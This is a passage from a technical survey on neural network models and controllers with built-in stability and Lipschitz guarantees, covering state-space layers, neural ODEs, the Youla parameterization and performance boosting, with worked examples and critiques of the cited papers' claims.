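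The first parameterization of the core builds on the bounded real lemma, which says that a linear system is stable with gain below $\gamma$ exactly when a certain LMI holds for some $P\succ0$. Massai and colleagues choose $C$, $D$ and the margin in the LMI freely. If the core has as many inputs as states, these choices determine $P$ and $K=A^\top PA$, and $A$ must have the form

$$A=P^{-1/2}QK^{1/2}$$

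with an orthogonal $Q$. A Cayley transform supplies $Q$.

This map always gives $A$ a positive determinant, because the Cayley transform in its formula only produces matrices with determinant 1. It therefore does not reach almost every square core with the prescribed gain, although Massai and colleagues state that it does. With one state, for example, it cannot produce $A=-0.5$. Allowing $Q$ to include a reflection would fix this.

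This $A$ is dense, so the core has to run step by step. The later form makes $A$ diagonal with complex entries

$$\lambda_j=\exp(-e^{\mu_j}+i\,e^{\theta_j}),$$

whose magnitude $\exp(-e^{\mu_j})$ is below 1 for every real $\mu_j$. (These $\mu_j$ are numbers, unrelated to the static functions.) It then fixes $P$ from $A$, scales $D$ to norm below $\gamma$, and shrinks $B$ and $C$ until the LMI holds. This also works for cores that aren't square, but fixing $P$ in advance excludes some systems with the prescribed gain. Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, use the diagonal form for controllers.

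The loss is visible in experiments. Massai and colleagues fitted both kinds of core to a linear system with eight states and a gain of 3. They built the system's $A$ matrix from rotations, so the determinant of $A$ was positive. The dense core had a much lower error at every prescribed gain bound from 1 to 12. The diagonal core's gain stayed well below 3 even when the bound allowed far more.

Full models with about 1,400 parameters gave the same ranking on recordings from two connected water tanks. The dense version had a test error of 0.316 and trained in 83 seconds, compared with 0.430 and 13 seconds for the diagonal one, though the errors varied enough between runs to overlap. The diagonal version's speed advantage grew with sequence length, but at a fixed 512 steps the dense core remained competitive when the number of states was large.

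To learn long memory, both forms need eigenvalues with magnitudes near 1 at the start of training. The diagonal form sets each magnitude directly. For the dense form, Massai and colleagues derived starting parameters that give all eigenvalues one chosen magnitude. Random starting values hurt the dense form much more than the diagonal one on systems with long memory.

### From an L2 gain to a Lipschitz bound

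An L2 gain compares each input only with the zero input. For a linear system it is also a Lipschitz bound, but the earlier recurrent network with two resting points had a finite gain and no Lipschitz bound. A gated unit, which multiplies one signal by the sigmoid $s$ of another, $y=v_1\,s(v_2)$, has the same problem even without memory. Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, the output is never larger in magnitude than the input, so the gain is at most 1. But at $v_2=0$ the slope with respect to $v_2$ is $v_1/4$, which grows without limit as $v_1$ grows.

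When its assumptions hold, L2RU's construction also guarantees a Lipschitz bound equal to the prescribed gain, a result that Massai and colleagues do not claim. The cores are linear and the theory requires Lipschitz static functions, so the factor $1+\gamma_i\zeta_i$ bounds differences between signals as well as the signals themselves. However, the tank models used gated linear units, which in their ordinary form have no Lipschitz bound.

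That Lipschitz bound is also a product over layers, with the looseness this brings. Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, avoid the product by passing energy matrices from layer to layer, as LipKernel does. They replace LipKernel's shift register with a general linear system:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad v_t=Cx_t+Du_t,\qquad y_t=\sigma(v_t).$$

With the multiplier $\Lambda$, the slope constraint implies

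$$\Delta y^\top S_{\rm out}\Delta y\le\Delta v^\top W\Delta v,\qquad W=\Lambda(2\Lambda-S_{\rm out})^{-1}\Lambda .$$

It remains to ensure that the linear part creates no energy:

$$\Delta x_{t+1}^\top P\Delta x_{t+1}+\Delta v_t^\top W\Delta v_t\ \le\ \Delta x_t^\top P\Delta x_t+\Delta u_t^\top S_{\rm in}\Delta u_t .$$

In rescaled coordinates this only requires a matrix $M$ of norm at most 1, which a Cayley transform provides. Cutting $M$ into four blocks and undoing the scaling gives the weights:

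$$\begin{aligned}
A&=P^{-1/2}M_{11}P^{1/2},& B&=P^{-1/2}M_{12}S_{\rm in}^{1/2},\\
C&=W^{-1/2}M_{21}P^{1/2},& D&=W^{-1/2}M_{22}S_{\rm in}^{1/2}.
\end{aligned}$$

Chaining the layers as in LipKernel then gives the Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ for models that start from state zero.

The formula keeps $S_{\rm out}\preceq\Lambda$ between layers, although the inequality allows anything below $2\Lambda$. As a result, the smallest bound it can certify for the two-neuron example with weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ is 1.41. This is better than the product of norms, which gives 2, but LipKernel's range allows a bound of 1.

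Yoshino and colleagues optimized both the weights and the inputs to find the largest sensitivity in models with a bound of 1. In models with up to eight layers and 32 states per layer, they always found a value between 0.996 and 1. Some models in the family therefore nearly reach the bound, but a trained model may stay well below it.

Their learning test was the one-state system $x_t=\alpha x_{t-1}+u_t$ with output $\tanh(x_t)$. For $\alpha=0.9$, a LipSSM with 50 parameters had a normalized squared error of 0.003, compared with 0.43 for the best LipKernel model. The LipSSM took 5 ms per evaluation, compared with 0.43 ms for LipKernel, and about ten times as long to train. Yoshino and colleagues present LipSSM as a way to model longer memory, but memory can't explain the whole difference in error. For $\alpha=0.1$, a kernel of length 3 captures nearly all of the system's response, yet LipKernel's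 error was at least 0.13, probably because it trained poorly on this task.

### Contraction in continuous time

All the models so far advance in fixed time steps. In a neural differential equation, a network specifies the rate of change $\dot x$ of the state, and a numerical solver computes the trajectory. *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Martinelli, Galimberti and colleagues, 2023) turned the acyclic REN into such a model, the NodeREN, by replacing $x_{t+1}$ with $\dot x$.

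The contraction argument now uses the derivative of $V=\Delta x^\top P\Delta x$ instead of its change over a step. Requiring $\dot V<-\Gamma$, where $\Gamma\ge0$ is again the weighted slope constraint, gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}-A^\top P-PA&-C_1^\top\Lambda-PB_1\\-\Lambda C_1-B_1^\top P&2\Lambda-\Lambda D_{11}-D_{11}^\top\Lambda\end{bmatrix}\succ0 .$$

Subtracting $2\omega P$ from the upper-left block ensures that distances shrink at least like $e^{-\omega t}$.

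This inequality is simpler than the discrete one because it contains $PA$ but not $A^\top PA$. Treating $PA$, $PB_1$, $\Lambda C_1$ and $\Lambda D_{11}$ as single unknowns makes it linear, without the extra matrix $E$. The direct parameterization again sets the whole matrix to $H=X^\top X+\varepsilon I$, takes $P$ from a second such product, and chooses $U=C_1^\top\Lambda$ freely. The upper-right block then gives $PB_1=-H_{12}-U$. With $P=1$, $U=0.5$ and

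$$H=\begin{bmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{bmatrix},$$

the model is $\dot x=-x+0.5\,\sigma(0.5x)$. The slope of its right-hand side lies between −1 and −0.75, so distances shrink at least like $e^{-0.75t}$. Martinelli and colleagues give a similar map for incremental IQCs.

Continuous-time models can easily use irregular measurements because they have a state at every instant, so the loss can compare that state with each measurement at the time it was taken. Martinelli and colleagues trained NodeRENs with about 150 parameters on a simulated damped pendulum, using noisy measurements at random times within three seconds. An unconstrained version could become unstable when simulated beyond those three seconds, but the contracting one could not. Ten contracting models trained on different sampling times all had small test errors, but the largest was 25 times the smallest, so the choice of sampling times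 mattered. A contracting model can describe the pendulum only around its hanging position, because the upright position is a second equilibrium.

### Discretization and the guarantee

A computer simulates a continuous-time model with a numerical solver, and the inequality does not cover the solver's steps. The simplest solver, explicit Euler, computes $x_{k+1}=x_k+hf(x_k)$ with step size $h$. For the one-state example, $h=1$ gives a contracting map with slopes between 0 and 0.25. With $h=2.5$, the slopes lie between −1.5 and −0.875, and trajectories can move apart.

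In general, let $\omega$ be the contraction rate in the norm defined by $P$, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $f$ in the same norm. One Euler step multiplies squared distances by at most

$$1-2h\omega+h^2L^2 ,$$

so it preserves contraction if $h<2\omega/L^2$. This is the calculation for the damped iteration of an equilibrium network. The limit can be severe. A lightly damped oscillator with eigenvalues $-0.1\pm10i$ needs steps below 0.002, although its oscillations take ten time units to decay by a factor of $e$.

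Implicit Euler, $x_{k+1}=x_k+hf(x_{k+1})$, has no such limit. Taking the inner product of $\Delta x_{k+1}$ with both sides of the difference equation gives

$$\|\Delta x_{k+1}\|_P\ \le\ \frac{\|\Delta x_k\|_P}{1+h\omega}\quad\text{for every }h>0 .$$

But each step now requires solving an equation for $x_{k+1}$, which brings back the extra computation of a general REN. Zakwan and colleagues describe the same trade-off for continuous-time controllers. Ordinary discretization does not preserve a controller's L2 gain, while a discrete-gradient method preserves it but makes each step implicit.

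Martinelli and colleagues also used an adaptive solver, which shortens its steps where it estimates a large error. This makes instability less likely in practice but does not guarantee that the computed trajectories converge. They left solvers that preserve general incremental IQCs to future work.

### The 1-norm and infinity-norm

Kuang and Lin, whose limit on the eigenvalues of such models the previous section derived, also give an exact description of the models. They prove that a Lipschitz vector field $f$ is weakly contracting in the 1-norm or ∞-norm if and only if

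$$f(x)=-\gamma x+\phi(x),$$

where $\phi$ has Lipschitz constant at most $\gamma$ in the same norm. In the 1-norm, weak contraction means that in each column of the Jacobian of $f$, the diagonal entry plus the magnitudes of the other entries is at most zero. The Lipschitz constant uses the same column sums but takes the magnitude of the diagonal entry too. Adding $\gamma x$ with a large enough $\gamma$ makes all diagonal entries nonnegative, and the two conditions coincide. For the ∞-norm, rows replace columns.

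No such theorem holds for the Euclidean norm. The rotation $\dot x_1=x_2,\ \dot x_2=-x_1$ is weakly contracting because it preserves Euclidean distances, but adding $\gamma x$ to its right-hand side gives a map with Lipschitz constant $\sqrt{\gamma^2+1}$, which exceeds $\gamma$ however large $\gamma$ is.

To train such a model, Kuang and Lin let $\phi$ be an ordinary network and set $\gamma$ to the product of its layers' norms. They choose activations for which this product tends to be tight. Raising the decay coefficient from $\gamma$ to $\gamma+\varepsilon$ makes distances shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\varepsilon t}$.

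This form also gives an explicit step limit. An Euler step of the stronger version multiplies distances by at most

$$1-h(\gamma+\varepsilon)+h\gamma=1-h\varepsilon\quad\text{if }h\le\frac1{\gamma+\varepsilon},$$

and the user already knows $\gamma$. The tests covered a flow in the plane and a network of four interacting opinions. The models had no inputs, so the guarantee limits only the effect of the initial state.

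### Comparison

In the table, "complete" refers to the matrix inequality that each construction uses. The last column gives the number of trainable parameters in learning tests, where the papers report that number.

| Model | Guarantee | Completeness | Cost per step | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic REN | Contraction, optional incremental IQC | Complete | All neurons in sequence | About 130,000 parameters, 1,024 steps |
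| R2DN | Contraction, optional Lipschitz bound with $D_{22}=0$ | Linear part complete for contraction alone | One pass through $\phi$ | About 130,000 parameters, 1,024 steps |
| L2RU, dense core | L2 gain | Only square cores whose $A$ has positive determinant | Dense matrix products, in time order | 1,358 parameters |
| L2RU, diagonal core | L2 gain | Not complete | Diagonal update, parallel over time | 1,385 parameters |
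| LipSSM | Lipschitz bound from state zero | Not complete | Dense matrix products in each layer | 50 parameters; bound checked with 8 layers of 32 states |
| NodeREN | Contraction or incremental IQC, before discretization | Complete for contraction of acyclic models | One or more evaluations, neurons in sequence | About 150 parameters |
| 1-norm and ∞-norm model | Weak contraction, no inputs | Exact form for $f$, but the bound on $\phi$ may be loose | One or more passes through $\phi$ | 4 states, 40 hidden units |

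## Controllers that keep the loop stable for every parameter value

A controller forms a loop with the machine it controls, and the loop can be unstable even if the controller and the machine are each stable on their own. Take the plant, as control engineers call the machine,

$$x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t .$$

Without control, the state of the system $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t$ halves at every step. The controller $u_t=-2x_t$ has no memory and a Lipschitz bound of 2, so it is stable too. But connecting the two gives $x_{t+1}=-1.5x_t$, and the magnitude of the state grows by half at every step.

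Training a contracting REN directly as the controller therefore does not guarantee a stable loop. The incremental small-gain theorem can guarantee stability, but for this plant, which has a Lipschitz bound of 2 from $u$ to $x$, it only covers controllers with a bound below 0.5, although $u=-kx$ stabilizes the plant for every $k$ between −0.5 and 1.5. An unstable plant has no finite gain, so the theorem doesn't apply.

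### The Youla parameterization

In the mid-1970s, Youla and Kučera concurrently found a description of all linear controllers that stabilize a given linear plant. Suppose the plant is

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t ,$$

where $w$ is a disturbance, $y$ the measurement and $v$ its noise. The designer first chooses a matrix $K$ that makes $A-BK$ stable and a matrix $L$ that makes $A-LC$ stable. The controller is then

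$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde y_t&=y_t-C\hat x_t,\\
u_t&=-K\hat x_t+\tilde u_t,\qquad \tilde u=Q(\tilde y),\\
\hat x_{t+1}&=A\hat x_t+Bu_t+L\tilde y_t .
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is an observer that estimates the state. The term $-K\hat x$ is the base controller, which already stabilizes the plant. The innovation $\tilde y$ is the difference between the measurement and the observer's prediction, and $Q$ is any stable system that maps the innovation to an extra control input.

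Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives the estimation error $e=x-\hat x$:

$$e_{t+1}=(A-LC)\,e_t+w_t-Lv_t,\qquad \tilde y_t=Ce_t+v_t .$$

The control $u$ cancels out of the innovation because it moves the plant and the observer's copy of the plant by the same amount. The output of $Q$ therefore never feeds back into its input. Disturbances drive the innovation, which drives $Q$, which drives the plant under the base controller. This is a chain of stable systems with no loop through $Q$, so it is stable however large the gain of $Q$ is.

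The scalar plant above is already stable, so we can use $K=L=0$. With a disturbance added, its innovation follows $e_{t+1}=0.5e_t+w_t$. Even $\tilde u=100\,\tilde y$ leaves the loop stable, although a single disturbance of size 1 pushes the state to about 100 before the state decays. The guarantee covers only stability, so good performance has to come from training.

To express the controller $u=-kx$ in this form, let $Q$ run its own copy of the observer and apply $-k$ to the measurement $\hat x+\tilde y$ that it can reconstruct:

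$$\hat x_{t+1}=(0.5-k)\,\hat x_t-k\tilde y_t,\qquad \tilde u_t=-k(\hat x_t+\tilde y_t).$$

This $Q$ is stable exactly when $|0.5-k|<1$, which is also the condition for $u=-kx$ to stabilize the plant. For example, $k=1$ satisfies this condition and $k=2$ does not. The same construction works for every linear plant, so every stabilizing controller comes from some stable $Q$.

Wang, Barbara and colleagues extended this result to nonlinear $Q$ in 2021. Every contracting $Q$ with a Lipschitz bound gives a loop that is also contracting and has a Lipschitz bound, and every controller that gives such a loop comes from such a $Q$. If $Q$ is a REN, any parameter vector therefore gives a stabilizing controller.

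### Nonlinear control within a limit

A nonlinear $Q$ can help even when the plant is linear. Revay and colleagues showed this on a stable plant with two states, where the control had to stay between −5 and 5 while countering step disturbances of size up to 10. Control and disturbance enter this plant at the same point, so the control $-w$ cancels a constant disturbance $w$. A linear controller responds in proportion to the disturbance, so if it uses the full 5 against a step of 10, it uses only 2 against a step of 4 and leaves half of that step uncancelled. A nonlinear controller can cancel the smaller step completely while staying within the limit for the larger one.

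For $Q$ they used the echo state network with 50 states and 500 neurons mentioned earlier. Because $Q$ cannot affect the innovation, they could compute the innovations for all training disturbances in advance. The plant's response is then a linear function of the trainable numbers $\theta_i$:

$$\text{response}=\text{response without }Q+\sum_i\theta_i\cdot\text{response to the }i\text{th output of }Q .$$

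If the objective and constraints are convex, finding the best $\theta$ is a convex problem, so a solver can find the global optimum. The objective was the sum of the output's magnitude over 25,000 training steps, with a disturbance that changed level every 50 steps.

In the tests, the nonlinear controller quickly drove the output to zero after small steps and reacted less strongly to large ones. The linear controller, trained in the same way, reacted too weakly to small steps and left a lasting error. Stability holds for every disturbance, but the training imposes the limit on $u$ only for the sampled disturbances, so $u$ might exceed it for others.

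### Nonlinear plants

By the separation principle, engineers can choose $K$ for a linear plant as if they knew the state, and choose $L$ without regard to $K$. A nonlinear version holds if the observer is contracting and satisfies the correctness condition described earlier. Without disturbances, the observer's error then decays exponentially whatever control input is applied. Suppose that a Lipschitz state feedback $u=k(x)$ makes the plant contracting, and that the next state is Lipschitz in $u$. Using the estimate $\hat x$ instead of $x$ adds $k(\hat x)-k(x)$ to the input, and this term decays along with the observer's error. The plant therefore converges to the trajectory it would have followed if the controller had used the exact state.

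In *React to Surprises*, Barbara and colleagues add a trainable $Q$ to such a design. They assume that the plant under its base controller is contracting and Lipschitz, and that the observer is contracting, Lipschitz and correct. $Q$ may also receive known external inputs $\eta$, such as a reference path. Their results depend on the plant, the measurements and the kind of stability:

| Plant | Measurements | Property of Q | Property of the loop |
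|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Partial | Contracting and Lipschitz | Contracting and Lipschitz |
| Nonlinear | Full state, no noise | Contracting and Lipschitz | Contracting and Lipschitz |
| Nonlinear | Partial | Finite L2 gain | Finite L2 gain |
| Nonlinear | Partial | Contracting and Lipschitz | Can lose both properties under disturbances |

In the first three rows, the Youla form also covers every controller that gives the loop the stated property. For the finite L2 gain row, this requires the base controller to have finite gain too.

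The full-state case works because the controller can compute the last disturbance exactly as $x_t-f(x_{t-1},u_{t-1})$, where $f$ is the plant model. This disturbance, called the innovation, does not depend on the control. With partial measurements of a nonlinear plant, the control no longer cancels from the error equation, so $Q$ can influence its own input.

Barbara and colleagues show the consequence with the plant and observer

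$$x_{t+1}=0.5|x_t|+u_t-\eta_t+w_t,\qquad \hat x_{t+1}=0.5|\hat x_t|+u_t-\eta_t .$$

The measurement is $y=x$, but this observer does not use it to correct its estimate. The base controller is zero, and $Q$ is the memoryless function $u=\min(2.5-5\tilde y,\,0)$, which has Lipschitz constant 5. With $w=0$, trajectories converge. With $\eta=0$ and $w$ held at 2, the state settles at −1.44 from $x_0=0$ and $\hat x_0=-1$, but from $x_0=-1$ and $\hat x_0=0$ it eventually cycles through about 6.31, −0.92 and −9.33. The loop is therefore not contracting, even though the plant, the observer and $Q$ are all contracting and Lipschitz.

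### Bounded tubes around the undisturbed motion

The loop in this example still cannot diverge. The error satisfies $|e_{t+1}|\le0.5|e_t|+|w_t|$ for every control signal, so with $w=2$ and an initial error of at most 1, it never exceeds 4. $Q$ therefore never outputs a control beyond −17.5, and a bounded control keeps the state bounded.

Barbara and colleagues prove this in general and call the property *d*-tube contraction, where $d$ collects the unknown disturbances and measurement noise. Let $\Delta\chi_t$ be the difference between two trajectories of the whole loop with the same inputs, known and unknown. Then

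$$|\Delta\chi_t|\ \le\ \kappa\,\alpha^t+c\,\max_{s<t}|d_s| ,$$

where $\alpha<1$, $c$ is a constant and $\kappa$ depends on the initial states. Ordinary contraction would have no second term. A disturbed trajectory thus ends up in a tube around the undisturbed one, and the tube's radius is proportional to the largest disturbance. A companion property, *d*-tube Lipschitzness, bounds the loop's outputs. Changing a known input changes the output at most in proportion. For unknown inputs, the bound grows with their total size, even if the two trajectories have the same ones.

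Without disturbances, the loop is contracting in the usual sense if the observer starts at the true state. If only the initial estimate is wrong, trajectories still converge exponentially, but $\kappa$ need not be small even when two trajectories start close together.

Barbara and colleagues recommend estimating disturbances as accurately as possible and giving the estimate to the controller as part of the known input $\eta$, so that less remains in the unknown input $d$. A designer who needs full contraction can also limit the Lipschitz bound of $Q$ so that its product with the bound from $\tilde u$ to $\tilde y$ stays below 1. This is the small-gain condition again, but it is milder here because $Q$ usually affects the innovation only weakly.

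### Which nonlinear controllers the form covers

The copying argument from the scalar plant also works for nonlinear plants. To reproduce any given controller, we build $Q$ from that controller and a copy of the observer. $Q$ applies the controller to the reconstructed measurement and subtracts the base controller's signal. The loop then behaves exactly as it would with the given controller. We still have to show that this $Q$ is contracting and Lipschitz.

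Barbara and colleagues prove that it is under two conditions. The base controller must be contracting and Lipschitz as a map from $\eta$, $u$ and $y$ to its output, and the given controller must stabilize the observer when the innovation acts as a disturbance on the measurement. Stabilizing the plant is not quite enough, because disturbances enter the plant and the observer in different ways.

The gap closes for observers of the classical form

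$$\hat x_{t+1}=f(\hat x_t,\eta_t,u_t)+\ell(\eta_t,\tilde y_t)$$

with a Lipschitz correction $\ell$ and a base controller that acts on $\hat x$. Such an observer is a copy of the plant with the particular disturbance $w=\ell(\eta,\tilde y)$ and the particular noise $v=\tilde y$. A controller that makes the plant's loop contracting and Lipschitz for all disturbances does so for these too. The Youla form then covers every controller that gives a contracting and Lipschitz loop, plus some that give only the tube property.

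### Performance boosting

Designers who can measure the whole state don't need an observer. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, write the plant as $x_t=f_t(\text{past states and controls})+w_t$ and count the initial state as the first disturbance, $w_0=x_0$. At each step the controller computes

$$\hat w_t=x_t-f_t(\text{past states and controls}),\qquad u_t=M_t(\hat w_0,\dots,\hat w_t).$$

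The first formula reconstructs the disturbance by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured state, an idea known in process control as internal model control. If the model is exact, $\hat w=w$, so $u$ depends only on the disturbances and $M$ operates in open loop.

The guarantee is $\ell_p$-stability of the loop, which means that disturbances in $\ell_p$ always lead to states and controls in $\ell_p$. A signal is in $\ell_p$ if the $p$th powers of its magnitudes have a finite sum or, for $p=\infty$, if the signal is bounded. The loop is $\ell_p$-stable whenever $M$ and the plant both are, because it consists of the two in series.

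Every controller that makes the loop $\ell_p$-stable also has this form. Given such a controller, let $M$ be the closed-loop map from disturbances to controls, which is $\ell_p$-stable by assumption. For the same disturbances, $M$ gives the same controls as the original controller, and induction over the time steps shows that the states agree too.

The completeness claim assumes that the plant is $\ell_p$-stable. For an unstable plant, the designer first adds a stabilizing base controller and treats the stabilized system as the new plant. The claim then holds only if the base controller is $\ell_p$-stable. Otherwise, a stable $M$ still gives a stable loop, but some stabilizing controllers may need an unstable $M$.

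Furieri and colleagues obtained an earlier form of this result in 2022 using neural system level synthesis. System level synthesis first designs two maps, one from disturbances to states and one from disturbances to controls, and then computes the controller from them. The two maps must be consistent with the plant's equations, and both must be stable, which is hard to ensure for a nonlinear plant. For example, with $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t+w_t$, the map $u=0$ is stable, but the state grows without limit. This cannot happen if the plant is stable, so only the map to the controls has to be designed.

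In practice, $M$ has a finite number of parameters, and Furieri and colleagues use a REN. Every parameter setting then gives a stable loop, but the REN might not be able to approximate every $M$ that the theorem allows. The earlier approximation theorem covers contracting operators with a Lipschitz bound, but they describe the question as open for the larger class of $\ell_2$-stable operators.

They tested the method in simulation on two vehicles that had to reach their targets without hitting obstacles or each other. A proportional base controller brought both vehicles to their targets but did not prevent collisions. A REN with only 8 states and 8 neurons, trained from 100 initial positions, learned to avoid the collisions. When training stopped after 25%, 50% or 75% of the planned passes, the vehicles took worse paths but still reached their targets.

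Collision avoidance, unlike stability, is not guaranteed, because it comes only from the cost function. In another test, the vehicles were not supposed to overshoot their targets vertically by more than 0.1. They violated this limit 67.49% of the time without a cost term for it and 5.43% of the time with one.

### Constraints

Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, replace the cost term with a more systematic procedure. They use the same kind of alternating optimization as Pauli and colleagues used for Lipschitz bounds, but copy each simulated trajectory instead of the weights. Gradient descent on the parameters of $M$ lowers the cost and brings the simulated trajectories closer to their copies. The method then moves each copy to the nearest trajectory that respects the limits on states and controls. This second step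 is simple because the allowed states and controls form convex sets, whereas the weights that respect the limits form a complicated set.

The loop is stable at every iteration because $M$ always stays within its stable family. The limits hold only for the sampled disturbances, and only if the simulated trajectories and their copies agree in the end. Giacomelli and colleagues have no proof that the procedure converges. In their simulations, the resulting controllers violated the limits less than those trained with a penalty, but were also more conservative.

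A stronger guarantee is possible if the boosting signal is bounded. Suppose a base controller gives $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u^b_t+w_t$ with $|w_t|\le0.1$, and the state must satisfy $|x|\le1$. If the trained part can only produce signals with $|u^b|\le0.4$, a state that starts within the constraint stays there for every choice of parameters, because $|x_{t+1}|\le0.5+0.4+0.1=1$.

Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems*, do this for plants modelled by a recurrent network with sigmoid activations. They use LMIs to find a linear base controller and an ellipsoid of states around the desired operating point. A state that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it, and the limits on controls and outputs hold there for all disturbances of a given size and all boosting signals in a chosen box. A larger box gives training more freedom but shrinks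 the ellipsoid, possibly until it is too small to be useful. For large disturbances or a large box, the LMIs may have no solution. Ravasio and colleagues validated the method on a simulated pH-neutralization process.

### Networks of plants and faster controllers

In a power grid or a group of robots, a central controller may not be able to collect all measurements in time. Performance boosting suits such systems because each subsystem's equation contains only its own state, its own control input and its neighbours' states. Subsystem $i$ can therefore reconstruct its disturbance $\hat w^{[i]}$ from local data and pass it through its own stable operator $M^{[i]}$. Furieri and colleagues prove that the whole network stays stable if it was stable without the added controllers.

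Subsystems could react sooner if they also received information about disturbances elsewhere. But if each operator uses signals from neighbouring operators, the operators form loops that can be unstable even when each operator is stable. The designer then needs a further condition on how the operators interact, such as an energy inequality like those used for dissipative layers.

$M$ can also be built from other models than the REN. Zakwan and colleagues use L2RU's state-space layers, whose linear recurrence runs in parallel over time. This suits performance boosting because the disturbances don't depend on $M$ when training with an exact model, so software can compute the controls for a whole trajectory at once. It must still simulate a nonlinear plant step by step. The layers' prescribed L2 gain matters when the model is inexact.

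### The two approaches compared

If the state is measured without noise, the innovation used by Barbara and colleagues is the same signal as the disturbance reconstructed by Furieri and colleagues. The two approaches then differ mainly in their conditions on the trained system and their guarantees for the loop.

| | Youla-REN | Performance boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Noisy outputs, if an observer can estimate the state from them | Full state without noise |
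| Prior knowledge | Plant model, base controller, contracting observer | Plant model, and a base controller if the plant is unstable |
| Guarantee with an exact model | Contraction and a Lipschitz bound, or the tube property | Disturbances in $\ell_p$ give states and controls in $\ell_p$ |
| Controllers covered | All that give a contracting and Lipschitz loop, under the conditions above | All that give an $\ell_p$-stable loop, if the plant and any base controller are $\ell_p$-stable |

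Contraction is the stronger guarantee, since an $\ell_2$-stable loop can still have two resting points under the same constant disturbance. But the designer has to find a base controller that makes a nonlinear plant contracting and, with partial measurements, a contracting observer. Performance boosting can start from a much simpler base controller, such as the proportional one for the vehicles. However, its restriction to measured states is serious, because with measurement noise the reconstruction $\hat w$ for a nonlinear plant would depend on the state and hence on past controls, which brings back the loop through $M$.

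### Residual reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often starts from a base controller too. In residual reinforcement learning, the total control is

$$u=K_b(y)+Q(y),$$

where $K_b$ is the base controller and $Q$ is a trained network that receives the measurement itself. Designing $Q$ takes neither a plant model nor an observer, but $Q$ now affects its own input. For the plant $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t$ with a base controller of zero, the residual $Q(x)=qx$ is stable only for $q$ between −1.5 and 0.5. A gain that acts on the innovation can have any value.

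Barbara and colleagues compared the two structures in simulation, training both by differentiating through a simulated plant. One test used a classic unstable linear plant with two states, for which the best controller lies very close to the edge of instability. The Youla-REN converged smoothly to a nearly optimal cost for all ten random seeds. The residual version, which also used a REN, never came close to the optimum and sometimes became unstable during training. After 1,500 and 4,000 passes, it seemed stable over the 100 seconds simulated in each training run, but longer simulations showed it was not.

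The next test used a linearized cart with a 10-metre pole, and the pole's mass could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. Because the model was inexact, $Q$ could influence the innovation, so Barbara and colleagues used the small-gain condition to limit the gain of $Q$, with a filter that allowed more gain at high frequencies. The Youla-REN stabilized the cart over the whole range of masses and performed about as well as a standard fixed optimal controller designed with the mass known. A residual LSTM without a gain limit did well for most masses but became unstable for light poles in simulations longer than the training runs.

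A residual REN with a gain limit was also stable but performed far worse. The small-gain condition depends on how strongly $Q$ affects its own input, and $Q$ affects the raw measurement much more than the innovation. The reported bounds and filter settings imply that the Youla form allowed $Q$ about 227 times as much gain as the residual form at every frequency. The filter also mattered because it replaced a uniform gain limit of 120 with one that rose from about 0.04 at low frequencies to about 3,000 at high ones, where quick corrections to the pole's angle need high gain. A linear $Q$ also performed considerably worse than the nonlinear one.

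They also trained LSTMs with no base controller, but this did not reliably produce a stabilizing controller. The best LSTMs needed many more passes to reach a cost similar to the Youla-REN's, and they too became unstable in longer simulations.

The remaining test used an objective that did not reward stability. It penalized the magnitude of the control, and penalized any excess over a soft limit 500 times as heavily, so doing nothing minimizes it. The plant was nonlinear, with three states, two of them measured. Barbara and colleagues describe it as unstable without control. More precisely, small deviations from zero die out, but the state grows without limit from a starting point such as $(2,-2,2)$. The Youla-REN reduced the objective well below the base controller's value, kept the control mostly within the limit and preserved stability. This was the only nonlinear plant of the three, so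 there is much less experimental evidence for the nonlinear theory than for the linear case.

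## What the guarantee means for a physical system

The stability theorems for learned controllers are statements about equations. To conclude from them that a machine is safe, an engineer needs all of the following:

1. The learned component $Q$ is contracting and has a Lipschitz bound.
2. The base controller makes the real plant contracting and Lipschitz.
3. The observer is contracting and Lipschitz, and it reproduces the plant exactly when there are no disturbances.
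4. The plant model is exact, or its error has a known limit that is small enough for the gain of $Q$.
5. The actuators deliver the commanded signal on time, and the computer evaluates the controller accurately.
6. A stable loop keeps the machine out of every dangerous state.

A direct parameterization proves only the statement about $Q$. The designer has to establish the statements about the plant, observer, model and hardware for each machine, and the last statement is false in general.

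### Model error

Take the earlier plant $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t+w_t$ with a base controller of zero and the observer $\hat x_{t+1}=0.5\hat x_t+u_t$. With an exact model, even $\tilde u=100\,\tilde y$ left the loop stable. Now suppose the real actuator is 10% stronger than the model assumes, so that 1.1 multiplies $u_t$ in the plant but not in the observer. The innovation $\tilde y=x-\hat x$ then follows

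$$\tilde y_{t+1}=0.5\,\tilde y_t+0.1\,u_t+w_t .$$

The control no longer cancels out of the innovation. A constant control $u$ shifts the innovation by $0.1u/(1-0.5)=0.2u$, and 0.2 is the largest gain from control to innovation for any signal. By the small-gain theorem, the closed loop is therefore stable for any contracting $Q$ with a Lipschitz bound below $1/0.2=5$.

If the actuator is 10% stronger, the loop with a constant gain $\tilde u=q\tilde y$ is stable when $q$ lies between −15 and 5. If it is 10% weaker, the range is −5 to 15. A designer who doesn't know the sign of the error must keep $|q|$ below 5, so the theorem's limit is exact in this case. With $q=100$ and the stronger actuator, the innovation grows 10.5-fold at every step.

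The guarantee also becomes weak close to the limit. If $Q$ has Lipschitz bound $\gamma$, the innovation can be up to $1/(1-0.2\gamma)$ times as large as it would be without $Q$. This factor is 1.25 for $\gamma=1$, 5 for $\gamma=4$ and 50 for $\gamma=4.9$.

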